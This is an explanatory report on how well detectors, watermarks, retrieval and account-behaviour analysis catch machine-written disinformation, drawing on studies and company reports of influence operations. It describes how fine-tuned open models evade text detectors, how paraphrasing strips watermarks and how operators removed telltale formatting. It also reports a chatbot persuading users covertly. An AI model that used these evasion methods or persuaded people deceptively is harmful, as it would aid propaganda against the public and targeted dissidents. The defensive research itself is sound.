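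Fine-tuning takes an attacker little time, money or data. In this study it took between 10 minutes and about three hours per model, cost between 3 cents and $26, and used at most 2,000 real posts. It wasn't designed to defeat any particular detector. Fine-tuning GPT-4o requires an account with OpenAI, which screens the training material. An attacker can avoid that by using an open model, but the retrained detector recognised text from the small Llama models more easily.

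People can't make up for the detectors' failure. Among 250 online participants, accuracy averaged 61.2% at telling ordinary GPT-4o posts from human tweets, and 53.9% when the machine posts came from the fine-tuned version. These figures leave out 94 participants who failed a simple check, such as recognising that a machine wrote a post beginning "As an AI assistant". Many of the rest looked for formal language, correct grammar and too many emojis, which helped with the ordinary posts but misled them about the fine-tuned ones.

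### Disaster posts and misleading benchmarks

False posts during a disaster could do harm within hours, for example if an invented call for help sends a rescue boat to the wrong address. In *CrisisFake*, Zhou and Zhan (2026) tested whether detectors could protect emergency services that monitor social media. They started with 3,000 human posts about nine disasters, including Hurricane Harvey. A language model extracted the facts from each post, and a version of Qwen2.5-7B fine-tuned on disaster posts wrote a new post from those facts. The researchers also made a lightly proofread copy of each human post and a more emotional version of each machine post, making 12,000 texts.

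Fast-DetectGPT, Binoculars and chat models acting as judges had AUROCs between 0.40 and 0.52 across 14 combinations of method and underlying model. OSM-Det, a detector built for social media, also scored 0.52. At its normal setting, the detector flagged 39.0% of machine posts and 37.8% of human ones.

Zhou and Zhan then set new thresholds using posts from 42 other disasters, aiming for a false positive rate of 5%. OSM-Det caught 10.4% of the machine posts and wrongly flagged 6.7% of the human ones. None of the 14 other combinations caught more than 3.6%. A better threshold couldn't help much, because the human and machine scores overlapped almost completely.

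Retraining the last layer of OSM-Det on disaster posts raised its AUROC to 0.82 on disasters it hadn't seen, but much of the improvement came from accidental formatting differences between the machine and human posts. When the researchers removed invented usernames from the machine posts, they sometimes left behind the letters "RT", which mark a retweet. These letters appeared on their own in 10.8% of the machine posts and in none of the human ones.

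To see how much such traces mattered, Zhou and Zhan built a classifier that used only seven surface features, such as length, hashtags and the stray "RT". It separated the original human posts from the plain machine posts with an AUROC of 0.78, compared with 0.73 for the retrained detector. After the researchers removed the formatting differences from all the posts and retrained the detector, its score fell to 0.59.

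Some of what the researchers removed may have been a real difference between people and machines. The machine posts had fewer hashtags than the human posts, as the fine-tuned GPT-4o posts did in the Canadian study. But the researchers had also deleted invented hashtags while cleaning the machine posts, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from the model.

The disaster posts were also an unusually hard test. The plain machine posts averaged only 13 words and mostly restated facts such as a death toll and a location. In 7% of cases, the machine post was identical to the proofread human post. A campaign that invents eyewitness stories would give a detector more text to analyze.

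Even so, the formatting problem is a reason for caution about high scores on other collections, including the 0.95 to 0.98 on the multilingual posts. Those detectors were also trained and tested on texts produced by the same process. When Macko and colleagues tried them on news articles from unfamiliar generators, Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars could outperform them.

### Which results come from false claims

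Of these five studies, only the one by Vykopal and colleagues focused on false stories, and the best detector it tested did well. The failures on fine-tuned models come from posts that express opinions or report true facts. About 2,000 of the 11,000 tweets that Dawkins and colleagues collected were about stories that fact-checkers had examined, including a claim that Covid-19 tests implant microchips, so some of the machine-written posts probably repeated false claims. However, the detection figures cover all topics together.

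Whether a post is true may make little difference to detection, because detectors respond to its wording. A detector that misses a machine-written tweet about Brexit is unlikely to catch a similar one that contains an invented statistic. The evidence from fine-tuned models therefore applies fairly directly to false posts of the same length and style.

Tests on essays and scientific papers are weaker evidence of how well detectors catch disinformation. Pangram's near-total failure against a rewriting tool, the missed abstracts from new models and the trouble with complex vocabulary all come from academic writing. Those effects could be larger or smaller in social media posts. In Epoch AI's test, for example, style imitation evaded Pangram much less often in blog posts than in scientific writing.

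These studies leave some likely combinations untested. Macko and colleagues covered 22 languages but didn't use generators fine-tuned on real posts. Dawkins and colleagues did use such generators, but only in English, and left translated posts to later research. None of the five studies included Pangram, and the GPTZero versions they tested date from 2025 or earlier. Current products may do better, but many posts are too short to scan with confidence. A 140-character tweet has about 25 words, a quarter of the minimum that Substack sets for a Pangram scan.

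## How much machine-written disinformation goes undetected, and how much harm does it do?

Nobody knows how much machine-written disinformation goes undetected, but much of what investigators have found got little response from real people. Gaps in text detection lead to harm only if all of the following are true:

1. People who spread disinformation use language models to write it.
2. Text detectors miss what the models write.
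3. Nothing else gives the operation away.
4. Real people see the text.
5. The text changes what they believe or do.

Propagandists certainly use language models, and in tests, detectors miss most short posts written by models fine-tuned on real posts. The evidence that much machine-written disinformation goes undetected, or that it does much harm, is weaker.

### Machine text among fact-checked posts

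In *Beyond Speculation* (2026), Macko, Anantha Ramakrishnan and colleagues looked for machine-written text in MultiClaim, a multilingual collection of social media posts that match claims professional fact-checkers have examined. They used two detectors, each based on a 9-billion-parameter language model but trained on different texts. A post counted as machine-written only if one detector gave it the maximum score of 1 and the other gave it more than 0. The share of such posts was 0.93% in 2021, 1.85% in 2023 and 2.15% in 2024. The collection ends in March 2024, so the last figure covers only three months and is more than two years old.

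These percentages come from AI-text detectors, so they can't measure how much machine-written text such detectors miss. A post that fools both detectors counts as human-written, so the percentages would leave out such posts even if there were many.

The estimated share of machine-written posts also depends on which detector scores them. From 2021 to 2023, the average score of all posts rose from 0.04 to 0.05 on one detector and from 0.27 to 0.36 on the other. From these increases, Macko and colleagues estimate that language models wrote at least 1.5% to 15% of the 2023 posts.

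They are also "highly confident" that models wrote or modified at least 1.7% of the 2023 posts. They calculated this by multiplying the share of posts that the detectors flagged, 1.85%, by 0.93, the lowest share of correct flags in their tests on labelled texts. But about half or more of the texts in those tests were machine-written, and a larger share of flags is wrong when machine texts are rare. In the test on social media posts, the detectors caught 49.9% of machine texts and wrongly flagged 1.08% of human ones. At those rates, if 2% of posts were machine-written, slightly more than half of the flags would be wrong.

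### Correcting the count for detector errors

The flagged posts are a mix of machine posts that the detector caught and human posts that it flagged by mistake:

flagged share = true share × catch rate + (1 − true share) × false positive rate

Solving for the true share gives

true share = (flagged share − false positive rate) / (catch rate − false positive rate)

With a false positive rate of 1% and a catch rate of 80%, the 2.15% for 2024 becomes (2.15 − 1) / (80 − 1), or about 1.5%. Other error rates give very different results:

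| False positive rate | Catch rate | True share | Machine posts missed, per 100,000 posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80% | 1.5% | 290 |
| 1.08% | 49.9% | 2.2% | 1,100 |
| 0.1% | 50% | 4.1% | 2,050 |
| 1% | 12.9% | 9.7% | 8,400 |

The second row uses the rates from the test on social media posts. One of the two detectors had trained on posts from the same collection, so the catch rate for unfamiliar posts is probably lower. The last row uses the rate at which a retrained detector caught posts from a fine-tuned GPT-4o in the Canadian study. That rate would apply only if every machine-written post were as hard to recognise as those, which is unlikely for early 2024, when many people were copying text straight from ChatGPT.

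If a detector flags machine-written posts hardly more often than human-written ones, as Zhou and Zhan found for short disaster posts, the formula divides by a number close to zero. The flagged share is then almost useless for estimating the true share of machine-written posts.

In two of the five tests on labelled texts, the false positive rate was about 5% or 6%. Those rates can't apply to MultiClaim, because the formula would give a negative share. The detectors flagged only 0.93% of the 2021 posts, so the false positive rate for that year can't have been much higher. If it stayed the same, false flags can't explain the rise to 2.15%. The increase is therefore better evidence than any single year's figure, although a change in topics or writing style could have raised the number of false flags.

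### Machine-written does not mean false

Macko and colleagues found that the detectors flagged as machine-written 1.36% of the posts that fact-checkers had rated false and 0.76% of those rated true. The second figure represents only six of 786 posts. In a separate collection of English news articles about US elections, the detectors flagged 3.27% of the fake articles and 2.61% of the real ones. The researchers conclude that their results don't show significantly more use of language models for disinformation than for legitimate writing.

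The differences between languages are hard to interpret. The flagged share of MultiClaim posts was highest in Polish (4.7%) and French (4.2%), but a detector's false positive rate can vary by language. The researchers ignored one detector's confident flags in Arabic, German, Italian and Russian because it had wrongly flagged more than 10% of human texts in those languages. Ignoring those flags would also make machine text look rarer in those languages.

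In a collection of posts on X (formerly Twitter) about the 2024 US election, the share flagged as machine-written rose from 0.44% in January to 2.39% in early November. The rise is consistent with growing use of language models before the vote, but the posts include ordinary political opinion as well as propaganda.

*Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (2026) describes a 2026 study that ran several detectors on more than 40,000 news articles and found a substantial rise in generative AI use, especially at local and college outlets. As ordinary writers use language models more, machine-written text becomes weaker evidence of a propaganda campaign.

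### A propaganda site that switched to a language model

In *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) studied one campaign before and after it began using a language model. The campaign's site, DC Weekly, posed as an American news outlet but belonged to a Russian influence operation. The researchers collected nearly everything the site had published before a BBC report exposed it in December 2023.

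Researchers could tell when the site had switched to machine-written articles without using a text detector. Until September 20, 2023, it copied stories from other websites, mainly RT and The Gateway Pundit, and replaced a few words. After that date the wording was new, but the articles often had the same facts, quotations and pictures as stories that Fox News or Russian state media had published the same day. The operators also left some of the model's notes in the published text. One note attributed the article to OpenAI's GPT-3, and others described the political slant the operators had requested.

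After the switch, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day. Wack and colleagues measured this increase against an earlier, busier period because output had dropped in the two months before the switch. They can't rule out that the operators changed something else at the same time, such as the number of staff.

They also report that the site covered a wider range of topics, but their main measure doesn't quite test this. They scored how evenly each article was spread over 28 topics, and the average score rose from 0.29 to 0.45. This means that individual articles mixed more topics, but a site could publish such articles and still cover the same subjects every day. Other evidence does show a change of subject, because articles about guns and crime became more common even after the researchers allowed for the wars in Ukraine and Israel.

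The new articles were no more persuasive than the old ones. In a survey, 880 American adults read articles about the war in Ukraine, chosen from ten the site had published before the switch and ten it published afterward. Reading either kind substantially increased agreement with the article's main claim. The older articles had a slightly larger effect, but the difference could be due to chance, and readers found the site equally credible in both periods. The survey drew on an earlier experiment, *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* Wack and colleagues see their result as further evidence that machine-written propaganda can be about as persuasive as the conventional kind.

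The language model mainly made this campaign cheaper to produce. Most of the articles were background that made the site look like a real newspaper. The site's purpose was to spread more than a dozen invented stories, mostly about corruption in Ukraine. One claimed that President Zelensky had bought luxury yachts, and it reached tens of thousands of social media users, including members of the US Congress. A detector might have flagged the background articles, but that would only have shown that the site used AI, as many real news outlets now do.

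### How investigators find operations

Companies that run social networks or chatbots now publish regular reports on the covert campaigns they have shut down. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) covers about a dozen on Facebook and Instagram, mostly from the first half of the year. All of them used generative AI, though some may have used it for little more than a fake profile photo. Meta says it identified the campaigns by how the accounts behaved, what equipment and internet connections they used, and how they were linked to each other.

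Better writing doesn't hide patterns in how a campaign runs its accounts. One Russian network, for example, set up Facebook pages months in advance, posted real news on them, and renamed them all at the same time just before it began a campaign in Hungary. Another campaign posted identical messages from different accounts within a very short time.

OpenAI and Anthropic can see what users ask their models to write, so they know which text came from their own models without judging its style. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes nine influence operations, and OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes four. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) adds another, a fake research institute that also appears in Meta's report.

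The table shows how six of these operations were discovered. The categories come from the Breakout Scale, which runs from One (content that stays in a single community on one platform) to Six. Category Four means the content has reached mainstream media.

| Operation | Reported by | What led to its discovery | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pro-Russian radio content in the Central African Republic | Anthropic | A tip from outside researchers | Daily FM broadcasts; Category Four |
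| About 70 fake news sites run by a French advertising agency | Anthropic | Near-identical articles on several sites within three minutes | Little engagement; Category Two |
| A commercial platform for manipulating Malaysian elections | Anthropic | Anthropic's own monitoring | About 1,000 fake accounts; Category Two |
| Pro-Russian articles on African news sites | OpenAI | A lead from Meta | 53 articles under one invented author's name; low Category Four |
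| A Chinese campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi | OpenAI | A user's requests to ChatGPT for help | At most 108 views for any meme found on one art site; no category given |
| The "International Burke Institute", a fake Russian-run research body | OpenAI | AI-generated social media posts | Few views of most posts; low Category Three |

The company does not credit an ordinary AI-text detector in any of these cases. The French network's text did give it away, but because several supposedly independent sites had published nearly the same article at the same moment. Investigators could have noticed this whether a person or a model had written the articles.

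A text detector would have been little help with much of the Burke Institute's website. OpenAI checked 36 articles there that carried experts' names and found that 34 were copied from work published elsewhere, sometimes with the wrong author's name attached. A detector would have been correct to classify those copies as human-written. The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write posts promoting the site, and OpenAI found the rest of the operation through those posts. Meta removed the institute's accounts from its platforms after OpenAI shared its findings.

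Some operators worry that their text will look machine-written. The people behind two of the operations in OpenAI's February report removed the dashes that ChatGPT tends to use, and in one case this left a garbled sentence on a Ghanaian news site. The operator in the Central African Republic told Claude, Anthropic's model, to avoid its usual formatting. These steps may have helped the text get past readers or detectors, but the company that ran the model could still see the requests.

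### Operations that nobody finds

No one can tell from the reports what share of operations investigators catch, because the reports include only operations that were found. The companies also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic says its cases are the most notable and aren't typical of misuse.

The Takaichi campaign shows how a model provider could miss an operation. In October 2025, a user connected to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan it, and the model refused. Later that month, the user asked ChatGPT to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had gone ahead without ChatGPT. The user's other reports mentioned Chinese models such as DeepSeek and Qwen running on the operators' own computers, where OpenAI can't see what people write. OpenAI learned about the campaign only because the user asked ChatGPT for help with the plan and the report.

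An operator who never used a commercial chatbot would leave no such record. Social networks could still notice the accounts. According to the user's own report, they removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within days. But a smaller operation with carefully separated accounts might avoid both kinds of detection. The most worrying case is a fine-tuned open model combined with accounts that behave like ordinary people, and investigators are least likely to have examples of it.

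In principle, one can estimate the total number of operations, including undetected ones, from the overlap between two companies' lists of operations they have found. If Meta finds 10 operations and OpenAI finds 8, with 4 on both lists, Meta has found half of the operations that OpenAI found. If the two companies search independently, Meta has probably found about half of all operations, so the total would be around 20. But the companies pass leads to each other, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. OpenAI also can't find operations that use only other companies' models, so even a careful estimate of this kind would miss some of the most important cases.

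The published cases may not be typical. Careless operators are easier to catch, so hidden campaigns may be more skilful. But large campaigns leave more evidence and attract more attention from journalists, researchers and the people they target, so one that reached millions of people would probably be harder to hide than one that reached 200.

### Who sees the text?

Anthropic reports that most of the content it found drew little genuine engagement. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two Chinese campaigns that criticised American data centres and tariffs. Both got little or no response, and OpenAI placed them in Category One. Meta reports that the Burke Institute's pages had about 200 followers, but OpenAI found that the operation's Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 each. An Israeli network had around 248,000 followers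 on Instagram, but it ran fake accounts to make its main accounts look popular, so follower counts can overstate the real audience.

Tweets from one Russian operation suggest that generating text easily isn't enough to reach a large audience. The operator had ChatGPT write seven tweets from a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on different X accounts. One tweet had more than 150,000 views on an account with over 600,000 followers, while another had 57 views on an account with 827 followers. OpenAI concludes that the size of the account's following probably mattered more than the use of AI to write the text.

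Russia's campaign during the 2016 US election reached an estimated 126 million people on Facebook before modern language models existed, although researchers still disagree about its effect. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* puts the campaign's staff at 400 and its output at almost 1,000 items a week at its peak. A language model could now do much of the writing, but it wouldn't automatically provide the audience.

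Operations can reach an audience through channels that people already follow. Anthropic found that content reached the most real people when state media distributed it. An operation in the Central African Republic broadcast daily on a radio station linked to the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation. Listeners heard the material as ordinary local programming. A text detector on a social network couldn't have protected them, because they didn't receive the material as a post.

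Campaigns can also reach readers by planting articles in real newspapers. One campaign defended an alleged Russian cult leader who had been arrested in Argentina. Its Facebook pages had only a few hundred followers each, but regional news sites appear to have published some of its articles. Editors are among the few people who could check such texts before readers see them, and detectors are more reliable on articles than on tweets because articles are longer.

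Researchers disagree about how much these limits matter. Macko and colleagues cite a 2023 paper in which Simon, Altay and Mercier call fears about generative AI and misinformation overblown, and later work pointing to overlooked risks in less-studied settings. The Central African case fits the second view, because a campaign that would be insignificant in a large country can matter more where there are few independent news sources.

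### Does it change minds?

Conversations with AI can be very persuasive. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues report that AI systems persuaded people better than debate champions did and were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports sizeable effects on political behaviour, so AI can change what people do as well as what they tell a survey.

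Most disinformation reaches people as posts and articles, not as conversations. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that a conversation with GPT-4o moved opinions on British political issues by 2.94 percentage points more than a written message from the same model, which made it 41% more persuasive. These figures imply that the message moved opinions by about 7 points and the conversation by about 10. A month later, 36% to 42% of the conversation's effect remained.

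Seven points from one message is a lot, but everyone in the experiment received the message, and the researchers asked for their opinions soon afterwards. On a social network, people may scroll past a post, see replies that contradict it or forget where they stood on the issue by the next day.

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, by Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (November 2026), studies something closer to covert influence in daily life. In an experiment with 3,160 people, a chatbot argued against users' views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up, without telling them it was trying to persuade them. After eight weeks, opinion had moved by the equivalent of about 1 percentage point. A single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly moved it by 21 points.

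The difference suggests that hiding an attempt to persuade doesn't make it more powerful, though it may simply have arisen because the open conversation focused on the policy while the covert arguments came up only now and then. Neither part of the experiment tested false posts from fake accounts. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that weeks of hidden messages would have a much larger effect than one focused conversation.

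Ordinary political advertising gives sceptics another reason to expect small effects. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) cites a study in which campaign ads changed vote choice by an average of 0.7 percentage points, too little to distinguish from zero. The paper's own experiment found a clear effect when researchers told a chatbot to argue for one side, but none when it discussed politics as it normally would.

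If the Russian tweet with 150,000 views was as effective as a campaign ad, which shifts votes by 0.7 percentage points, and each view came from a different voter, it would have changed about 1,000 votes. That could decide a very close local election but would rarely matter in a national one. The tweet with 57 views would probably have changed none. The estimate of 1,000 is generous, because many people who see a political tweet can't vote in the election or already agree with the tweet.

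Repeated disinformation could have a larger effect than tests of a single message suggest. *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* describes the illusory truth effect, in which people become more likely to believe a claim after seeing it several times. Campaigns already exploit this by posting the same message from many accounts. A language model can reword the message for each account, so the campaign looks less coordinated and is harder to find by searching for copies. But a campaign whose accounts have few real followers may not reach anyone often enough for repetition to work.

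### Harm to a few people

Some operations can do serious harm without a large audience because they target particular people. The Chinese user's reports to ChatGPT described more than 100 tactics, many meant to silence government critics. Operators claimed to have filed thousands of false complaints against one dissident's X account and created dozens of fake accounts that looked like his. When OpenAI checked, X had restricted the real account, and a search for his name returned the fakes.

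According to the same reports, operators spread a fake obituary and photographs of a gravestone for another dissident, Jie Lijian, in 2023, when he was alive. OpenAI doesn't say that a language model wrote the obituary. To someone in his position, it would matter little whether a person or a machine wrote it, or whether the wider public believed it.

Anthropic also found an operation that cloned an activist's account and used it to hold live conversations with his contacts inside Iran. The operation combined a false identity with conversation, the more persuasive format in experiments. View counts and the Breakout Scale would capture little of the harm, because the people at risk are a few contacts who believe they are talking to someone they know.

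## What can be done where text detectors fail?

Platforms and investigators can check a text's claims, look for a watermark, search a provider's stored outputs or study how accounts behave. Each method can expose some text that detectors miss, but all of them work poorly on a short opinion post that a fine-tuned open model wrote for a carefully run account.

### Is machine authorship the right target?

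Detecting machine-written text is not enough to identify disinformation, because much machine-written text is true and people write plenty of disinformation themselves. Tal Schuster and colleagues made this point in 2020 in *The Limitations of Stylometry for Detecting Machine-Generated Fake News*. Stylometry is the analysis of writing style. People tend to write differently when they lie, but a language model's style stays much the same whether its text is true or false. A classifier can therefore recognise the model's style without detecting the user's intentions.

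Schuster and colleagues built two test collections in which honest and dishonest writers use the same kind of model. In one, the model completes a writer's text, and in the other it helps with editing. Classifiers that relied on style failed to separate legitimate uses from those that introduced false information.

In the later US election news data that Macko and colleagues examined, detectors flagged fake articles only slightly more often than real ones. If half of all articles were fake, a flagged article would have only a 56% chance of being fake.

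Authorship matters more in astroturfing, which uses many accounts that falsely appear to belong to separate people. Suppose 200 accounts supposedly run by local residents have together published 1,000 posts, all written by a fine-tuned GPT-4o. At the rates in the Canadian study, a detector retrained on that model's posts would flag about 129 of them, compared with about ten of 1,000 typical human posts. But the investigator must already suspect that the accounts belong together, and GPTZero would be no help.

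### When a fake-news classifier learns machine style

Some classifiers try to judge directly whether news is fake. *Fake News Detectors are Biased against Texts Generated by Large Language Models* (Su, Zhuo and colleagues, 2023) tested ten versions of five small networks on this task. The human-written articles, both real and fake, came from two collections, one of celebrity news and one of political news. ChatGPT then wrote a fake article from the headline and description of each human-written fake, producing 4,084 for the celebrity collection and 97 for the political one.

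The table gives the share of each kind of article that three of the networks classified correctly as real or fake.

| Network | News | Real, by people | Fake, by people | Fake, by ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-large | Celebrity | 92.6% | 67.6% | 99.9% |
| RoBERTa-large | Celebrity | 80.9% | 78.0% | 99.9% |
| DeBERTa-base | Political | 90.2% | 43.3% | 100% |
| RoBERTa-large | Political | 30.4% | 68.0% | 100% |

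The near-perfect scores in the last column are less encouraging than they look, because the networks had probably learned to recognise ChatGPT's writing. When Su and colleagues had ChatGPT reword real articles, the networks did much worse on the reworded versions than on the originals and tended to classify them as fake.

The training data made this mistake almost inevitable. All the real articles came from people and all the ChatGPT articles were fake, so a network could use machine style as a perfect sign of falsehood. Adding reworded real news to the training set narrowed the gap. The bias therefore comes from the examples, as with the line breaks in scientific abstracts, and is not inherent in fake-news classifiers. But a developer who collected machine text mainly from propaganda sites would reproduce the bias, and the classifier would flag accurate reporting that a journalist had polished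 with a chatbot.

### Checking claims instead of style

A claim checker picks out a factual statement, searches for evidence or an earlier fact-check, and assesses whether what it finds supports the statement. Su and colleagues call this approach knowledge-based detection, as opposed to methods that analyze only the text.

Claim checking avoids the worst failure of text detectors, because fine-tuning a model to write like a real Twitter user doesn't make its claims truer. It also works on human-written lies. If a campaign rewords 20 false claims into 1,000 posts, fact-checkers have to investigate only 20 claims, and a program can search for posts that repeat them. The program has to compare the posts' meaning and not just their wording, because "Vaccines cause autism" and "Vaccines do not cause autism" share almost every word.

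Claim checking is weakest when speed matters most. An hour into a flood, for example, nobody has yet published evidence that could disprove an invented call for help. Claim checking also can't expose a false crowd expressing real opinions, or true facts selected to mislead.

A correct verdict may not help readers, either. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna and colleagues (2024) showed people a chat model's verdicts on news headlines. The model correctly identified about 90% of the false headlines, but its verdicts didn't significantly improve people's ability to tell true headlines from false ones. When it wrongly called a true headline false, people believed that headline less. Newer models should make fewer such mistakes, but the experiment is a reason to measure how readers respond to verdicts as well as whether the verdicts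 are correct.

### How a watermark works

A watermark is a statistical pattern that a provider adds to its model's word choices. Anyone with the right secret key can test for it. Adobe Experience League's *The AI Watermark Paradox* describes an influential method that John Kirchenbauer and colleagues proposed in 2023. In a simple version, it has four steps:

1. Before each token, the program combines the secret key with the previous token to split the vocabulary into a "green" half and a "red" half.
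2. It slightly raises the scores of the green tokens, then picks a token as usual.
3. To test a text later, a checker uses the key to recreate every split and counts the green tokens.
4. The checker calculates how likely a writer without the key would be to produce so many green tokens by chance.

Someone who doesn't know the key should pick green tokens about half the time. For a text of *T* tokens, the test score is

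z = (green tokens − T/2) ÷ √(T/4)

Suppose that a watermark raises the green share to 68%:

| Length in tokens | Green tokens | z | Chance of at least this many in human text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 17 | 1.8 | 5% |
| 100 | 68 | 3.6 | 0.02% |
| 200 | 136 | 5.1 | under 0.0001% |

This test repairs several of the failures of ordinary detectors. It needs no examples of a new model's writing, because the provider knows the key from the first day. The false positive rate follows from the arithmetic and shouldn't depend on whether the author writes in a second language or has a predictable style. (Repeated phrases can upset the calculation, so a careful checker counts each of them once.)

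A stronger watermark pattern works on shorter texts but restricts the model more. The post *Watermarking AI Text with Markov Chains* describes a method that sorts words into seven groups and steers the order in which the groups follow one another. Marked text matches the expected order nearly always, compared with about two sevenths of the time for unmarked text. Ten matches in a row would occur by chance in unmarked text about four times in a million. To follow the order, the model has to avoid most of its vocabulary at nearly every step.

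Claude's text watermark doesn't favour any list of words. According to Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), it is a version of Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, one of a family of methods that goes back to a 2022 proposal by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. A program normally uses a random number to choose between likely words such as "overcast" and "grey". With the watermark, it calculates that number from a key and the few preceding words. Each word keeps its usual probability on average, but a checker with the key can test whether the choices fit the calculated numbers.

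### What a watermark needs

Watermarking works only where a model has several suitable words to choose from. Anthropic gives the example of "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", after which only "Mathematica" is right. Factual passages and computer code offer fewer such choices, so they carry less of the watermark than other text.

Watermarks are also less informative when a person and a model both contribute to a text. If Claude corrects only the grammar of a person's essay, it may change too few words for a watermark to be detected. If it translates the essay, it chooses every word, so the translation carries the watermark. An accurate news article could therefore test positive because an editor had it translated, so a positive result doesn't show that a text is false.

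Short posts are a serious obstacle to watermarking. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) requires providers that sign it to watermark free-form text longer than 200 tokens, and exempts "very short text". The threshold is about 150 words, six times the length of a typical tweet. An investigator could sometimes get around this by testing several posts together. The Russian operator who had ChatGPT write seven tweets from one prompt would have received perhaps 250 tokens in a single answer. If the model had watermarked that answer, the investigator could have tested the seven tweets as one text, even though each was too short to test alone.

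Rewriting weakens a watermark by more than the share of tokens replaced, because in the simple method changing one token also changes the split for the next. If someone replaces a quarter of the tokens at random, only 56% of neighbouring pairs survive (0.75 × 0.75), and the green share falls from 68% to about 60%. A 100-token text without a watermark would have at least that many green tokens about 3% of the time. If each split depends on the four preceding tokens, only 24% of tokens survive along with all four before them. The green share then falls to 54%, which human text would reach about a quarter of the time. In Sadasivan and colleagues' experiments, the paraphraser DIPPER removed most of a watermark in five rounds.

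Each test also covers only one provider, so checking whether *any* model wrote a text means running every provider's test. With ten independent tests, each with a false positive rate of 1%, about 9.6% of human texts would test positive on at least one. Stricter thresholds would reduce that figure but miss more of the marked text.

### Why open models escape

An open model is one whose developer has published its weights, the numbers it learned in training. The methods above add the watermark when a separate program uses the model's probabilities to pick the next token. Someone who downloads the weights also controls that program and can leave the watermark out. A developer could train the model to produce marked text, but the user could weaken the mark by training the model further.

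Watermarking therefore offers no protection when a propagandist runs an open model fine-tuned on real posts, and detectors did worst on text from models fine-tuned this way. Watermarking could help when the fine-tuned model runs on a provider's own servers, as GPT-4o did in the Canadian study, if the posts contain enough text.

### Watermarks in use in 2026

Google already uses SynthID to mark most of the text its models generate, according to Information Age's *Anthropic’s Claude to watermark AI-generated text*. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists 19 Claude models with text watermarks, including all the recent ones, and says the watermarks apply worldwide. The mark may be unreliable on six of the older models if a user changes the settings for picking tokens.

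OpenAI has been more cautious. Slashdot's *OpenAI Is Adding Text Watermarking In ChatGPT and Codex* (2026) reports that the company's watermark, textGrain, is coming to ChatGPT and the programming tool Codex, but at first only for users in the European Union. Developers who connect their own software to OpenAI's models can choose to turn it on, but a propagandist has no reason to do so. A propagandist outside the EU could also get unmarked text from ChatGPT and aim it at European readers.

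OpenAI's performance figures for its text watermark are modest. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports that the test catches about 80% of watermarked 200-token passages at a target false positive rate of 1%. Suppose a platform checks a million texts of that length, 20,000 of them watermarked. The test would correctly flag 16,000 texts and wrongly flag 9,800, so 62% of its flags would be right. If someone had changed a quarter of the words in the watermarked texts, the test would catch only 3,400 of them, and 26% of its flags would be right. Pangram does better than the watermark test on unedited chatbot prose. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026) calls text watermarking an early technology with "significant limitations".

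Most readers can't run these tests. Anthropic offers its watermark detector only in a private preview, mainly to regulators, journalists, fact-checkers and researchers. Aaronson, who used to work at OpenAI, said he was "disappointed" that the public has no effective detection tools (Byrne, 2026, *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise*). Restricting access does have a clear benefit, because a propagandist with a public detector could keep editing a text until it passed.

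### Searching a provider's stored outputs

A provider can also keep a copy of everything its model writes and search the copies for near matches to a suspicious text. Krishna and colleagues (2023) proposed this method, called retrieval, in *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*. They also built a strong paraphraser, DIPPER, to test the method against.

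One program checks a suspicious text against a database of stored AI outputs. It represents each text as a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, then looks for stored texts with similar numbers. A paraphrase changes the words but keeps most of the meaning, so its numbers should still be close to the original's. In a database of 15 million outputs, the search found 80% to 97% of the paraphrased texts while wrongly matching 1% of human ones.

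Retrieval, which compares a text with a database of a provider's stored outputs, addresses a weakness of detectors and watermarks, which lose evidence when a text is rewritten. It works less well on short or commonplace texts, since thousands of people may have written something almost identical to "Lower taxes now!" As the database grows, a human text also becomes more likely to resemble something in it by chance. A large provider would store far more than 15 million outputs and might need a stricter similarity threshold.

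Storage itself is affordable. Suppose a provider generates a billion answers a day, each about 300 tokens long. Each answer's text takes up roughly 1.2 kilobytes and its list of numbers another 1.5, for a total of 2.7 terabytes a day, or about 1,000 terabytes a year. At an assumed $20 per terabyte per month, storing a year's archive would cost $20,000 a month, and searching it quickly would cost more than that.

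Privacy is the harder problem. People ask chatbots about illnesses, legal disputes and their employers, and the answers often repeat what they wrote, so a leak of stored answers would expose private details. Even a search tool that returned only "match" or "no match" could let someone test guesses about what another person had asked.

The European code therefore treats such logging as optional and insufficient on its own. Providers that use it must log only the model's output, protect the data and delete it when it has served its purpose. They must let users control what the provider logs and how long it keeps the data. A propagandist could presumably use that control to avoid leaving a searchable copy, and text from an open model would never enter a provider's archive.

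### Evidence from account behaviour

Accounts leave evidence that doesn't depend on the wording of their posts, such as when they post, which links they share and which devices they use. Investigators relied heavily on this evidence in the operations that companies have reported, and it remains useful even when text from a fine-tuned model evades every detector.

A common approach is to look for accounts that repeatedly act at the same time. Suppose two unrelated people who share the same link have a one in 20 chance of doing so within the same minute, because news alerts reach them together. The chance that they do this with five links in a row is one in 3.2 million.

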